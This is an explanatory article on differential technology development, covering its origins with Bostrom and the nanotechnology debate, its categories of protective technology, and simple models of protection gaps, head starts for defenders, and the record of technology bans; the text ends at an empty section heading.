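# Differential Technology Development and Its Lists of Protective Technologies

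## What differential technology development means and where it came from

Differential technology development (DTD), which many writers call "differential technological development", is the proposal to influence the relative timing of technologies so that those that reduce risk arrive before those that increase it, or in place of them. For example, a vaccine can prevent an epidemic if it is ready before the virus begins to spread, but can only shorten the epidemic if it arrives two years later. Advocates of DTD write mainly for people who fund research or regulate technology, and most advocates have engineered diseases and artificial intelligence (AI) in mind.

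Anders Sandberg's 2024 book chapter *Differential Technology Development* uses vaccines as a historical example. People began long sea voyages well before they had vaccines, but Sandberg sees no strong reason why the two had to come in that order, and he thinks the opposite order would have spared the New World massive pandemics. That is a little optimistic, since someone would also have had to vaccinate people on both sides of the Atlantic. Still, the order does look accidental. Chinese records of smallpox inoculation start in 1549, and the practice may be several centuries older, so a crude form of protection may have existed before Columbus sailed, though far from the people who would need it.

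People sometimes deliberately choose the order in which technologies are developed. Sandberg gives the example of encryption. Fully developed quantum computers will be able to break nearly all the encryption systems now in use, and everyone in the field expects this. So the US National Security Agency, Google and others have been racing to put quantum-safe encryption in place before quantum computers become that powerful.

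### Bostrom's definition

The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, surveyed the ways humanity might go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential, and spent five paragraphs near the end on what he called "differential technological development". He thought that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, probably nobody can prevent its development, at least in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but not for tiny robots that copy themselves in the wild, because a single breach could end humanity. People can still affect how fast technologies develop and, potentially, in what order. He therefore recommended trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies".

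The accelerating half of this definition is broader than it looks. Bostrom used the word "especially" to give priority to technologies that lessen the hazards of other technologies, so on a literal reading the definition also includes technologies that don't, such as a better painkiller.

In Bostrom's main example, slowing dangerous technology was a way to buy time. He expected that a destructive self-replicating nanorobot would be considerably easier to build than a defence against it. This would create a protection gap, a period when the danger exists but working protection does not. Bostrom wanted states to keep the enabling machinery from spreading until reliable countermeasures were in place, if necessary by using force against a state that refused to join in. He was concerned more with the order in which technologies were deployed and spread than with the order in which they were invented.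 He wanted defences to be working before offensive capabilities reached many independent powers, because a secret that many people share is extremely hard to contain.

He also counted technologies that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless they were developed by "countries we identify as responsible", in which case he counted them as an advantage. So from the start, whether a development was welcome depended partly on who was doing it.

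Bostrom changed the wording of his definition in a 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", roughly that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation very likely unless societies change how they govern themselves. The physicist Michael Nielsen compares the two definitions in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024). In the later one, Bostrom wrote of retarding the "development" of dangerous technologies rather than their "implementation", and singled out those that raise existential risk. He also added risks "posed by nature" to those that beneficial technologies should reduce, so a system for deflecting asteroids explicitly counts.

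### The nanotechnology debate

People tried to speed up the development of defensive technology long before the idea had a name. Sandberg suggests that the first to try may have been the Mohists, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi in China's Warring States era. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours. They also developed defensive warfare techniques and spread them to cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical.

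When Bostrom wrote the first version of his paper in 2001, the discussion around him was largely about nanotechnology. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler had published *Engines of Creation*, a book about machines that build things molecule by molecule. Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" of this kind could spread like pollen, out-compete real bacteria and turn the biosphere to dust within days. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey of such devices, describes this as perhaps the best-known danger of molecular nanotechnology. Writers had voiced fears of runaway machines in every decade since the 1910s, but according to the survey, Drexler's book was the first to discuss safeguards for replicators at the molecular scale.

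Drexler's general conclusion was already close to DTD. According to a reviewer for Foresight International, he concluded that the benefits of technology and the pressure of competition push people onward, and that a fatal error becomes more likely as the pace increases. Since nobody can slow the pace, people need more foresight to direct technical change in safer directions. At least in this summary, Drexler's conclusion includes DTD's idea of steering technology but not its idea of retarding dangerous technologies.

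The argument reached a much larger public in April 2000, when Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* in the magazine *Wired*. Joy (2000) compared the weapons of the twentieth century with three technologies of the twenty-first: genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Building a nuclear weapon had required, at least for a time, rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale activity. He argued that the newer technologies would require knowledge but no large facilities or rare materials, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups and even individuals. He also warned that, unlike bombs, the products of these technologies could copy themselves.

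Joy proposed "relinquishment", meaning that researchers should give up work on self-replicating technologies. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy in 1998, replied in October 2000. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that the developments were inevitable and that the right response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

Bostrom agreed with Kurzweil that a general ban would probably fail, and he took the danger at least as seriously as Joy did. If people cannot choose whether a technology arrives but can influence when, they should work on the timing. It is hard to say how much of this view he owed to either man, but he thanked Joy for discussions. He also presented an earlier version of the paper in April 2001 to a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had cofounded to prepare for nanotechnology.

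### Later versions, and a mistake about the origin

Over the following decade, other writers questioned whether to compare only technologies. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, writing about the prospect of machines more intelligent than people, proposed "differential intellectual progress", meaning that a society should increase its wisdom, philosophical sophistication and understanding of risk faster than its technological power. For AI, this means that work on safety should outpace work on capability. Brian Tomasik took up the phrase in 2013 and tentatively suggested speeding up the social sciences and the spread of a cosmopolitan outlook relative to technology in general. He treated technology as a whole as increasing risk on average, though with caveats. Bostrom's version cannot express this because it only ranks technologies against one another.

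In 2014, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a reason to care more about the order in which technologies arrive than about the speed of progress. Growth has physical limits and must eventually level off, so a civilisation that grows faster mostly reaches the same plateau sooner. For the far future, it matters more whether the civilisation reaches that plateau intact. The argument depends on giving the far future great weight. Readers who don't will find speed more attractive than Christiano did, because faster technological progress looks like one of the best ways to improve people's lives over the next few decades.

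Bostrom's 2002 paper has a section titled "Differential technological development", in which he presents the phrase as his own coinage and defines it. He returned to the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on the risks of machines that far exceed human intelligence. The book reached many more readers than the paper had, and several later texts mistakenly name it as the source. Sandberg cites it for the first statement of the concept, and Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues also credit it in their announcement of a 2022 paper that Sandberg co-authored.

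DTD began as a general proposal about dangerous technologies, and AI became its main subject later. In 2002, Bostrom explained the idea through nanotechnology and biotechnology, then brought in superintelligence as something worth having early. Sandberg writes that Bostrom introduced DTD to explore how the timing of advanced AI, relative to other technologies, affects the risks, but this describes Bostrom's discussion in 2014 better than the one in 2002.

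More recent writers have tended to stress acceleration. Toby Ord, another philosopher, endorsed the strategy in *The Precipice* (2020) because preventing a risky technology may be too difficult, while speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones may still be possible. In writing on AI governance, the accelerating half of the strategy is now called "defensive acceleration". The hope is that governments could regulate AI lightly if defences against its misuse came early enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on AI policy, is pessimistic about this. For the approach to suffice, defences would have to work in every relevant domain, against every weapon of mass destruction, which the agenda considers a very strong requirement. It grants that the approach may avert some of the risks, which is all that Bostrom asked of acceleration in 2002, when he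 paired it with delay.

### Responsible innovation and the 2022 paper

Until 2022, nearly all of this discussion was among people already worried about human extinction. That year, five researchers, most of them at Oxford, released the preprint *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) to bring the idea to a wider research and policy audience. They believed it was the first academic article to state a principle of DTD comprehensively, and they explained the idea in the vocabulary of an existing field, responsible innovation.

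Responsible innovation is a tradition in research policy whose members try to anticipate and shape the social effects of new technologies. The label dates from this century, but Stilgoe and Guston, in *Responsible research and innovation*, call the underlying ideas perennial and say they needed restating because scientists had stopped talking much about their social responsibility. In a well-known 2013 framework, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten say that innovators should anticipate consequences, reflect on their own assumptions, include the people a technology will affect, and respond to what they learn. All four recommendations are about how to proceed. Researchers at EDHEC, a French business school, note that it is generally impossible to define responsible innovation in advance, or even to tell whether a particular innovation is responsible.

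The tradition also covers much more than safety. In 2021 Owen, René von Schomberg and Macnaghten called it "a move from risk governance to innovation governance", and two other proponents wrote in 2016 that it includes a technology's effect on values, morals and social relations. Both remarks appear in *The Luddites' Veto*, a hostile article in *Reason* whose author fears that inventors will have to prove that they are not disturbing prevailing morals. DTD is much narrower, because a technology could pass all its tests and still be unjust, or unwelcome to the people who have to live with it.

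Sandbrink and his co-authors argued that efforts at responsible innovation had largely aimed at shaping individual technologies. For example, a committee that reviews a coal plant can ask for filters or a hearing with the neighbours, but it will not normally ask whether public money for solar panels would do more about the plant's emissions than any change to the plant, because solar panels are a different technology and outside its remit. Sandbrink and his co-authors proposed looking at the whole portfolio of technologies that a government or funder can influence, finding pairs in which one reduces the risk from another, and acting on their timing. Their chief evidence that people can do this was climate policy, where governments have for years advanced low-emission technologies ahead of others. In Sandberg's version of the definition, DTD means to "leverage risk-reducing interactions between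 technologies by affecting their relative timing".

This definition is narrower than Bostrom's. It excludes the painkiller, which doesn't make any other technology safer. Read strictly, it also excludes the asteroid deflector, which protects people from nature rather than from another technology.

### The four categories

Sandbrink and colleagues sort the technologies in such a portfolio into four kinds. "Protective technology" is a convenient term for three of them: safety, defensive and substitute technologies.

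Risk-increasing technologies cause harm, either insidiously or through their potential to cause a catastrophe. A coal plant, for example, does a little measurable damage every day in normal use. A method for making a pathogen more transmissible may do no harm for decades and then do a great deal after a single accident or theft.

Safety technologies reduce harm by modifying the risky technology itself. Sandberg's example is carbon capture, which lets a power plant keep burning fossil fuel with lower emissions. Another is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents people from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States began fitting these locks to its weapons in the 1960s. Resentment in the military delayed their introduction for many years, and officers allegedly set the codes to all zeros on purpose. Safety technologies in general have this weakness, because they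 only work if whoever runs the dangerous technology wants to use them.

Defensive technologies reduce the risk from another technology without modifying it. Sandberg includes seat belts, airbags, safety glass and crumple zones because they add features without changing the car's basic technology. This classification is debatable, since one could equally say that a crumple zone modifies the car, or that carbon capture adds a feature to the power plant. The line between safety and defensive technologies therefore depends on what counts as part of the risky technology. A vaccine against an engineered virus is a clearer case because it changes neither the virus nor the laboratory, and a government can stockpile it without the laboratory's permission.

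Substitute technologies give similar benefits at lower risk. The standard example is clean energy in place of fossil fuels, and another is the replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals. Sandberg also gives an example from biology. Some researchers have proposed vaccinating wild animals with a live virus that spreads from one animal to the next, which would be cheap but plainly risky. A delivery method without a virus could do the same with less danger. Substitutes don't need cooperation from the makers of the risky technology either, but users have to prefer them or at least find them affordable.

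Putting seat belts in the wrong category probably matters little, because the categories are mainly useful for finding candidate technologies. Forgetting that there are three kinds of protective technology is a more serious error. Nielsen observes that people often shorten DTD to working on defensive technologies rather than offensive ones. That description would not bring carbon capture or solar power to mind, even though the 2022 paper used climate policy as the example to introduce DTD.

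### Three names in two years

The five authors considered other names before publishing, chiefly "responsible innovation sequencing" and "differential progress". They kept "differential technology development" because it best fit the literature on responsible innovation, though they saw merit in also counting methods and institutional design as technology, as Muehlhauser and Salamon might have wished. The preprint came out in October 2022 with the subtitle "A responsible innovation principle for navigating technology risks". The December 2023 revision called the approach "an innovation governance consideration" instead of a "principle". *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed article, appeared in *Science and Public Policy* in July 2024 and gave the approach a new name.

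The abstracts changed along with the titles.

| | October 2022 | December 2023 | July 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the authors propose | A "principle" that calls for using interactions between technologies | An approach that involves "considering opportunities" to affect timing | "Risk-sensitive innovation", which uses interactions to reduce specific risks |
| Relation to responsible innovation | Past efforts have largely shaped individual technologies | "Not a substitute" for broader responsible innovation governance | No statement |
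| Risk-increasing technologies | Delay | Delay or halt | Delay or halt |
| Use late in the spread of a harmful technology | May still be useful | No statement | No statement |
| Risks from synthetic biology and AI | "Potential catastrophic risks" | "Potential risks" | "Risks" |

The largest change came between October 2022 and December 2023. In its 2022 abstract, *Differential technology development* presented a principle that "calls for" a certain course of action. The revised abstract by Sandbrink and colleagues made a much smaller claim, offering "one lens" that may help to generate options for other people to weigh more holistically. A funder who accepts the principle has a reason to favour protective technologies, while one who accepts only the lens has a reason to list them and then consider everything else as well. The revision also dropped the criticism of earlier work on responsible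 innovation and the word "catastrophic".

Other changes made the proposal stronger. The later versions add the option of halting a dangerous technology, where the first abstract mentioned only delay. In its abstract, *Risk-sensitive innovation* also drops the disclaimer about not being a substitute and states that the approach "can" address risks from emerging technologies, which in 2022 the authors had described as potentially promising. All three versions keep the three protective kinds of technology, the idea of acting on relative timing, and two conditions for doing so: people must be able to foresee or identify what a technology will do, and they must be able to change when it arrives. The authors judge in each version that both are "sometimes viable".

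The old name is still in use. The journal article lists "differential technological development" as a keyword, and Sandberg's chapter, which draws on the same paper, came out two months later under the title *Differential technology development* (2024).

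## Why the order in which technologies arrive changes the risk

Advocates of DTD focus on timing because many of them doubt that anyone can permanently prevent a useful technology. Bostrom (2009) stated a general form of this doubt in *The Future of Humanity*. His "Technological Completion Conjecture" holds that if scientific and technological work does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If this is right, a government that cancels a research programme would change when a capability arrives, and perhaps who gets it first, but would not prevent it from arriving.

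### The technology completion conjecture

The conjecture is about capabilities, such as flying or reading a genome, rather than particular machines. Bostrom expects neglected capabilities to arrive anyway, either by an indirect route or because general progress in instruments and understanding makes the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator is an example of the indirect route, because electronic computers supplied its capability decades before engineers built the machine. Sandberg counts the calculator itself as evidence for the conjecture, since Babbage conceived it in the 1820s and engineers had built most of it by 1991.

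Sandberg's other examples are Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine, which anticipated the helicopter, and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's 1923 remarks on using genetics to improve human health, which anticipated gene therapy. These examples are weak evidence because they include only ideas that people eventually realised, and because there is no deadline after which a missing technology counts as having failed to arrive.

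A better reason to believe something like the conjecture is that many people can act independently. Sandberg points to the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when a single actor can impose an outcome on everyone, for example by publishing a secret. Even if all the actors mean well, some will misjudge the consequences. Suppose that 50 laboratories could each build something harmful, and that each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. This assumes that the laboratories neither coordinate nor share what they know. Doing either would lower the figure.

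Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult for people ever to reach. Or a capability might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even while other research continues. The second possibility matters most for DTD, because it includes a permanent and successful ban. The conjecture doesn't apply if research stops altogether.

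The argument for working on timing assumes only that a particular dangerous technology will probably arrive, which is a weaker claim than the full conjecture. Bostrom (2019) added that even where protection can't come before the danger, a shorter gap between them makes it more likely that other countermeasures, or luck, will hold until the protection arrives. The conjecture also sets no deadline and would still be true if a capability arrived three centuries late, so changing only the date may make a large difference.

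### Path dependence

Sandberg describes the conjecture as, in a sense, a denial of path dependence, the tendency of early developments to shape later ones. He lists several ways this happens. An early technology attracts investment that puts it ahead of its rivals. It can set the standard that later products have to meet, and it becomes more useful as more people use it. It also influences public attitudes and the first regulations. For example, in the 1950s the US Navy chose light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water, for its submarines. The design later dominated civilian nuclear power, although engineers knew how to build several others.

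The conjecture and path dependence are compatible if the conjecture describes what people can do and path dependence describes what they use. Bostrom allows for this, since he says that obtaining a capability doesn't imply using it. Risk depends on what people use, so a safer reactor protects nobody if it exists only as a design. Sandberg finds the same effect inside single projects, where safety features often do little if engineers add them late. He calls this a small-scale form of DTD and relates it to the locks on nuclear weapons.

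People can't develop technologies in any order they like, because some depend on others. A telescope needs clear glass, and Emanuel Swedenborg saw in 1714 that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need an engine powerful enough for its weight. Still, Sandberg thinks many technologies develop slowly and independently of one another, which leaves their order largely to chance. Some are invented only long after they become feasible, as semaphore systems for long-distance signalling were.

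Sandberg gives two examples of orders that might have been better: vaccines before ocean voyages, and space rockets before nuclear weapons. He thinks the second would have created some chance that people would be living away from Earth by the time a nuclear war could threaten everyone on it. The rocket example is much less convincing. Germany was firing V-2 rockets at London in 1944, the year before the first nuclear test, so rockets did come first, by a few months. Sandberg's scenario needs a lead of many decades, long enough to build settlements that could survive without help. With that lead, states could also have mounted their first nuclear weapons on mature missiles almost immediately. Rockets are therefore useful for attack as well as escape, whereas a smallpox vaccine has hardly any use in spreading smallpox.

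Timing also determines what kind of society receives an invention. Bostrom suggests that if civilisation is gradually getting better at handling dangerous technologies, that is a reason to delay the riskiest ones, or at least to avoid hurrying them. Economists have given one reason to expect such improvement. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) summarises models by Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner in which richer societies spend more of their effort on safety, because extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer while survival matters as much as ever. However, Aschenbrenner's model can also support faster growth, since a society that gets rich sooner starts spending heavily on safety sooner.

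### The protection gap as a calculation

A small calculation makes the argument about order more precise. Its numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real technology. Suppose that a danger arrives in year 5, that protection arrives in year 15, and that the hazard between those dates is a constant 2% a year. The protection gap is ten years long. If h is the yearly hazard and G is the length of the gap in years, the chance of a catastrophe is

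P = 1 − exp(−h × G)

where exp(−h × G) is the chance of getting through the whole gap safely. With these numbers, P = 1 − exp(−0.02 × 10), or about 18.1%. Simply adding up ten years of 2% would give 20%, which is too high because it counts some worlds in which the catastrophe has already happened.

| Scenario (illustrative) | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Gap | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
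| Starting point | Year 5 | Year 15 | 10 years | 18.1% |
| Protection three years earlier | Year 5 | Year 12 | 7 years | 13.1% |
| Danger three years later | Year 8 | Year 15 | 7 years | 13.1% |
| Both three years earlier | Year 2 | Year 12 | 10 years | 18.1% |
| Protection first | Year 5 | Year 4 | None | 0% |

Speeding up protection by three years or delaying the danger by three years lowers the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points. Moving both dates by the same number of years changes when the catastrophe would happen but not how likely it is. Bostrom notes that many people would prefer even an unavoidable disaster to come later. A general speed-up of research would have a different effect because it would shorten every wait, including the gap between the danger and the protection.

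In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could separate useful techniques from harmful ones for long. In a passage Clancy quotes, he guessed that secrecy around military science lasts "perhaps half a decade". Von Neumann meant this as a reason for pessimism, but in the example above, delaying the danger by five years would cut the chance of catastrophe from 18.1% to 9.5%. Clancy similarly replies that several years could be quite valuable if AI might soon transform society.

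How much it helps to get protection a few years earlier depends on the hazard rate. At 30% a year, a ten-year gap between the danger and the protection brings a 95% chance of catastrophe, and shortening the gap to seven years only reduces this to 88%. When a danger is that severe, protection has to arrive almost as soon as the danger does.

Progress can do harm if it brings forward a dangerous technology but not the protection against it. Clancy imagines a philanthropist whose grants make scientific institutions more effective. The grants speed up a discovery that lets individuals engineer powerful bioweapons, but they don't affect the AI companies that produce the best defences. In the illustrative example, bringing only the danger forward by one year would lengthen the gap before protection arrives and raise the chance of catastrophe to 19.7%.

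### What the calculation leaves out

Real protection is usually partial. If the technology that arrives in year 15 removes 80% of the hazard, 0.4% a year remains. Over the next fifty years, that remainder adds as much hazard as the original ten-year gap did, and the total chance of catastrophe rises to 33%. Bostrom acknowledges that DTD alone can't solve a vulnerability that persists because good protection is much harder to develop than the means of destruction, or because attackers keep the advantage even once technology is fully mature.

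Adoption also takes time. If protection phases in evenly over six years, the hazard averages half its old level during that period, which is equivalent to three more years of full exposure. The chance in the original example then rises to 22.9%. A government that brought an invention forward by three years but took six years to distribute it would be back at 18.1%. Producing and distributing a vaccine may therefore deserve as much attention as developing it.

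The hazard will rarely stay constant either. Suppose it climbs steadily from zero in year 5 to 4% in year 15, because each year more people learn the skills needed for an attack. The average is still 2%, so the starting chance remains 18.1%. Bringing protection forward by three years now removes the three years with the highest hazard and cuts the chance to 9.3%, while delaying the danger by three years removes the three with the lowest hazard and cuts it only to 16.6%. If the climb began only when the danger arrived, a delay would postpone the whole climb and the two actions would again be equally valuable. The equal values in the table therefore hold only under certain assumptions about what drives the hazard.

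Clancy used forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to estimate, year by year, the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen will kill more than 1% of the world's population. In the tournament, 170 people debated long-run risks. About half were subject experts and half were "superforecasters", people with a strong record in short-term forecasting. Clancy left out futures in which AI transforms the world or some other cause has already ended humanity.

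| Yearly chance of such a pandemic | To 2030 | 2030 to 2050 | 2050 to 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Subject experts | 0.18% | 0.41% | 0.13% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected the hazard to rise and then fall, though the fall the superforecasters expected is too small to support strong conclusions. By the experts' figures, a year of complete protection in the 2040s would prevent about three times as much risk as a year in the 2080s. Clancy doesn't know how much of the decline the forecasters attributed to better science. If much of it comes from science, faster research could make the dangerous period end sooner as well as start sooner.

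The simple calculation also treats the two dates as independent, but they often aren't, because research tends to follow visible danger. Clancy reports that the US institute responsible for infectious disease research got large funding increases in response to AIDS in the 1980s and in anticipation of bioterrorism in the 2000s, and that about 5% of new academic papers after May 2020 concerned covid-19. If delaying the danger by three years also delayed the search for protection by three years, the gap would be just as long. This is mainly a problem for the delaying half of DTD. People who delay a danger need to keep others interested in it during the extra time.

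Some dangers come from a single event rather than building up year by year. *Superintelligence 27*, a guide to part of Bostrom's 2014 book, refers to his distinction between "state risks", which accumulate for as long as the world remains in some condition, and the "step risk" of a single transition. The gap calculation only covers state risks. Bostrom recounts an example of a step risk from 1942, when Edward Teller, while working on the atomic bomb, worried that a nuclear explosion might conceivably ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. The calculations had to come before the test because, if Teller had been right, any protection that arrived afterwards would have been useless, however short the gap.

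### Faster science and the head start of large organisations

In the calculation so far, everyone gets a technology on the same day. Clancy drops this assumption in an appendix to his report and concludes that permanently faster science could favour defence even if nobody steers it.

He reasons that new technologies are expensive at first, so large organisations get them before small ones. At its peak, the American atomic bomb project employed about one in a thousand of the country's workers, and only states have ever built nuclear weapons. The companies behind the mRNA vaccines against covid-19 each employ thousands of people. Most people don't want to cause mass death, so groups that do will tend to be small. They also can't advertise for staff or ask the world's experts to check their work.

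Clancy turns this into a simple model. The stock of technological capabilities grows by a fraction g each year. A share s of them is defensive and a share o is offensive. Very large organisations, such as the US government, can use a new capability immediately, while everyone else has to wait T years. If the stock starts at A₀, then in any year t after the first T years, large organisations have

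Aₜ = A₀ × (1 + g)^t

and small ones have what the large ones had T years earlier:

aₜ = A₀ × (1 + g)^(t − T)

He assumes that only small groups use offensive capabilities, while large organisations defend. The ratio of defensive to offensive capability is therefore (s × Aₜ) / (o × aₜ). The starting stock cancels, and so does the year, because t − (t − T) = T. What remains is

ratio = (s / o) × (1 + g)^T

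which matches the formula that Clancy prints. The ratio rises with g because the head start lasts a fixed number of years, and faster science produces more new capabilities in those years. As an illustration, suppose that research yields equal shares of defensive and offensive capabilities and that small groups are 20 years behind. With 2% growth, the defenders have 1.49 times as many capabilities as the attackers. With 4% growth they have 2.19 times as many.

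The algebra is correct, but the result depends heavily on T staying fixed. If growth doubled and the delay halved, the ratio would barely move, and whatever speeds up research could plausibly also make new technology cheaper sooner. The result also depends on the assumption about who attacks. States have built most of the world's most destructive weapons, and Bostrom worries about technologies that would give powerful states an incentive to strike first. If large organisations attack too, defenders have no head start over them, and the ratio falls to s / o regardless of the speed of science.

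A ratio can also improve while the danger grows. In the illustration, half of the capabilities available to small groups by year 30 would be offensive with either 2% or 4% growth, but the total would be 1.22 times the original stock with 2% growth and 1.48 times with 4%. The model counts every capability equally, so it can't distinguish many minor threats from a single virus that nobody can stop.

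Clancy put the argument in an appendix because he found, to his surprise, that safer science would probably make little quantitative difference. By analogy with science's effect on ordinary mortality, he estimated that an extra year's worth of better science might reduce the yearly risk of extinction by about 0.26%. He calculated that the reduction would have to be about 2% to outweigh the harm of entering the dangerous period a year earlier. That threshold comes almost entirely from his assumption that each year brings roughly a 2% chance of a transformation that ends the period anyway. The period would then last about fifty years on average, so one more year would add about 2% to its length. His 0.26% estimate is rough, but it would have to be too low by a factor of about eight to reverse the result.

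### When AI removes the head start

The model also shows how AI could weaken the defenders' position. Clancy supposes that AI gives small groups a fraction x of the capabilities that only large organisations would otherwise have. Small groups then have aₜ + x(Aₜ − aₜ), and the ratio becomes

ratio = (s × Aₜ) / (o × [aₜ + x(Aₜ − aₜ)])

Dividing the top and bottom by Aₜ, and using the fact that aₜ / Aₜ = 1 / (1 + g)^T, gives

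ratio = s / (o × [(1 − x) / (1 + g)^T + x])

In Clancy's report, this formula ends in "+ 1" instead of "+ x". This must be a slip, because the formula should reduce to the earlier one when x = 0, meaning AI gives small groups nothing extra, and the printed version doesn't. His conclusion still holds after the correction, because faster science still raises the ratio for any x below 1.

Continuing the illustration with equal shares and a 20-year delay, the advantage shrinks quickly as x grows:

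| Fraction x that AI gives to small groups | Ratio with 2% growth | Ratio with 4% growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.49 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| 0.9 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When x = 1, the term containing g disappears and the ratio is s / o. Small groups get everything large organisations have on the same day, and the speed of science no longer affects the balance.

An x of exactly 1 is an extreme case. AI can more easily give a small group a design, or instructions for following it, than a vaccine factory or thousands of trial volunteers. That limit may not help the defenders much, because a small group may be able to start an epidemic without the kind of factory that can be needed to stop it. The x that matters is the one for offensive capabilities, which could be close to 1 even while small groups are far behind in most other things. The defenders' remaining option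 in the model would then be to raise s relative to o by getting researchers to produce more defensive capabilities and fewer offensive ones.

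## Slowing dangerous technologies and speeding protective ones

People can shorten a protection gap by delaying the dangerous technology or speeding up the protective one. If the hazard is constant, a year gained either way is worth the same, so the choice depends mostly on which date people can change. Governments have tried both. They have restricted many technologies, though some people nearly always got around the restrictions, and have deliberately sped up a few, often at great expense.

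### Which bans have held

Many of the failed bans in Sandberg's survey began with an established industry that wanted to keep out a competitor, often while claiming to protect the public. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it. In the United States, the music and film industries supported bills against the phonograph and the video recorder. These bills either failed or ended in a tax on recording media.

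Whether the margarine ban failed depends on what one wanted from it. It lasted 63 years, which an advocate of DTD would consider a very long delay. But people elsewhere kept making and improving margarine, so the ban delayed only its use in that country. That kind of ban would do little against an engineered virus, which could spread across the border.

In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls, because it worried about criminals and national security. But encryption methods are algorithms, which anyone can carry abroad as computer code. The growth of trade over the internet made the controls even harder to enforce, and they largely failed.

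By contrast, production and use of recreational drugs remain widespread after decades of enforced bans, and criminals have kept innovating, for example by designing new drugs that the law doesn't cover. But the bans drastically reduced scientific research into the drugs. Sandberg thinks bans generally affect research and commercial development more than the technologies themselves, because most researchers work openly in organisations that try to obey the law. This is useful if the danger is still at the research stage, but harmful if the ban stops law-abiding researchers who would have developed the protection.

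Sandberg's successful cases include two bans that came before the weapon. A 1995 United Nations protocol, in force since 1998, prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people. The International Committee of the Red Cross praised it as the first time since states outlawed exploding bullets in 1868 that a weapon of military interest had been banned before anyone used it in battle. A 1977 convention prohibits military weather modification with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. Cloud seeding had been tried during the Vietnam War, but nobody has yet made weather control militarily useful.

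These two cases, blinding lasers and weather modification, are weak evidence that a ban can stop something people badly want. Armies seem to have little interest in blinding lasers, and some have developed weapons that dazzle people instead, which may partly get round the protocol. Weather modification was already limited and unreliable. Most countries also banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep, and Sandberg attributes that success simply to very low demand.

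Nuclear weapons are a better test, because several states have strongly wanted them. Governments could not keep the general principles secret, but because building a bomb takes difficult practical engineering, they could restrict access to raw materials, processes and key components. Sandberg thinks that political pressure has done more than legal restrictions to maintain this system. Biological weapons have a treaty too, but no organisation enforces it. A strong taboo seems to be limiting their spread for now.

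Sandberg infers from these cases that a ban can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure or has an obvious use, when few people want it, or when a single body decides and enforces. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when they have strong reasons to want it, or when many regulators, developers and customers are involved. He does not rank these conditions, but visible infrastructure seems to matter a lot, since the ban on nuclear weapons has partly held despite strong demand and many independent states. An engineered pathogen would need much less equipment, and Sandberg expects someone to develop such deadly "lightweight" technologies sooner or later, regardless of the law.

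Secrecy is another way to delay a technology. Under a 1952 law, the US government can forbid inventors to publish patents that would harm national security. These secrecy orders appear to have kept inventions out of the public domain, and they reduced follow-on invention even after officials lifted them.

### Whether a partial ban is worth having

Sandberg found no watertight ban. Bostrom had written in 2002, in a passage that Nielsen quotes, that it would be "exceedingly difficult to make a ban 100% watertight", at least for technologies that need neither rare materials nor large factories.

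Nielsen considers this too dismissive. He points out that the locks on his house are useful even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Similarly, public opposition didn't stop nuclear power overall, but it plausibly stopped or considerably delayed certain kinds of nuclear technology that had large commercial potential. Opponents made these so expensive to develop that few people explored the possible designs, even without a legal ban. Nielsen concludes that commercial potential depends partly on public sentiment, so a large market today doesn't prove that a technology is unstoppable. He leaves open whether this delay was good for humanity. It may not have been, since nuclear power can replace coal.

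A partial ban gives people more time even against the self-replicating machines that worried Bostrom, although the comparison with house locks seems to fail there, because a household can survive a burglary and humanity might not survive one breach. If the chance that somebody builds the dangerous thing is 20% each year without a ban and 4% with a leaky one, the ban reduces the chance of a breach over ten years from 89% to 34%. The extra time is valuable if someone uses it to develop a defence, which was Bostrom's reason for wanting to delay nanotechnology. He and Nielsen therefore disagree less about the usefulness of partial bans than Nielsen's criticism suggests.

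Restrictions can also work through a single supplier. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto computer chips, and in 2018 the United States pressured it to restrict sales to China. Nielsen doesn't doubt that others could copy the machines, but he thinks it might take well over a decade. This is close to Sandberg's condition of a single point of decision, although here the decision is a company's rather than a regulator's.

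### What deliberate acceleration has achieved

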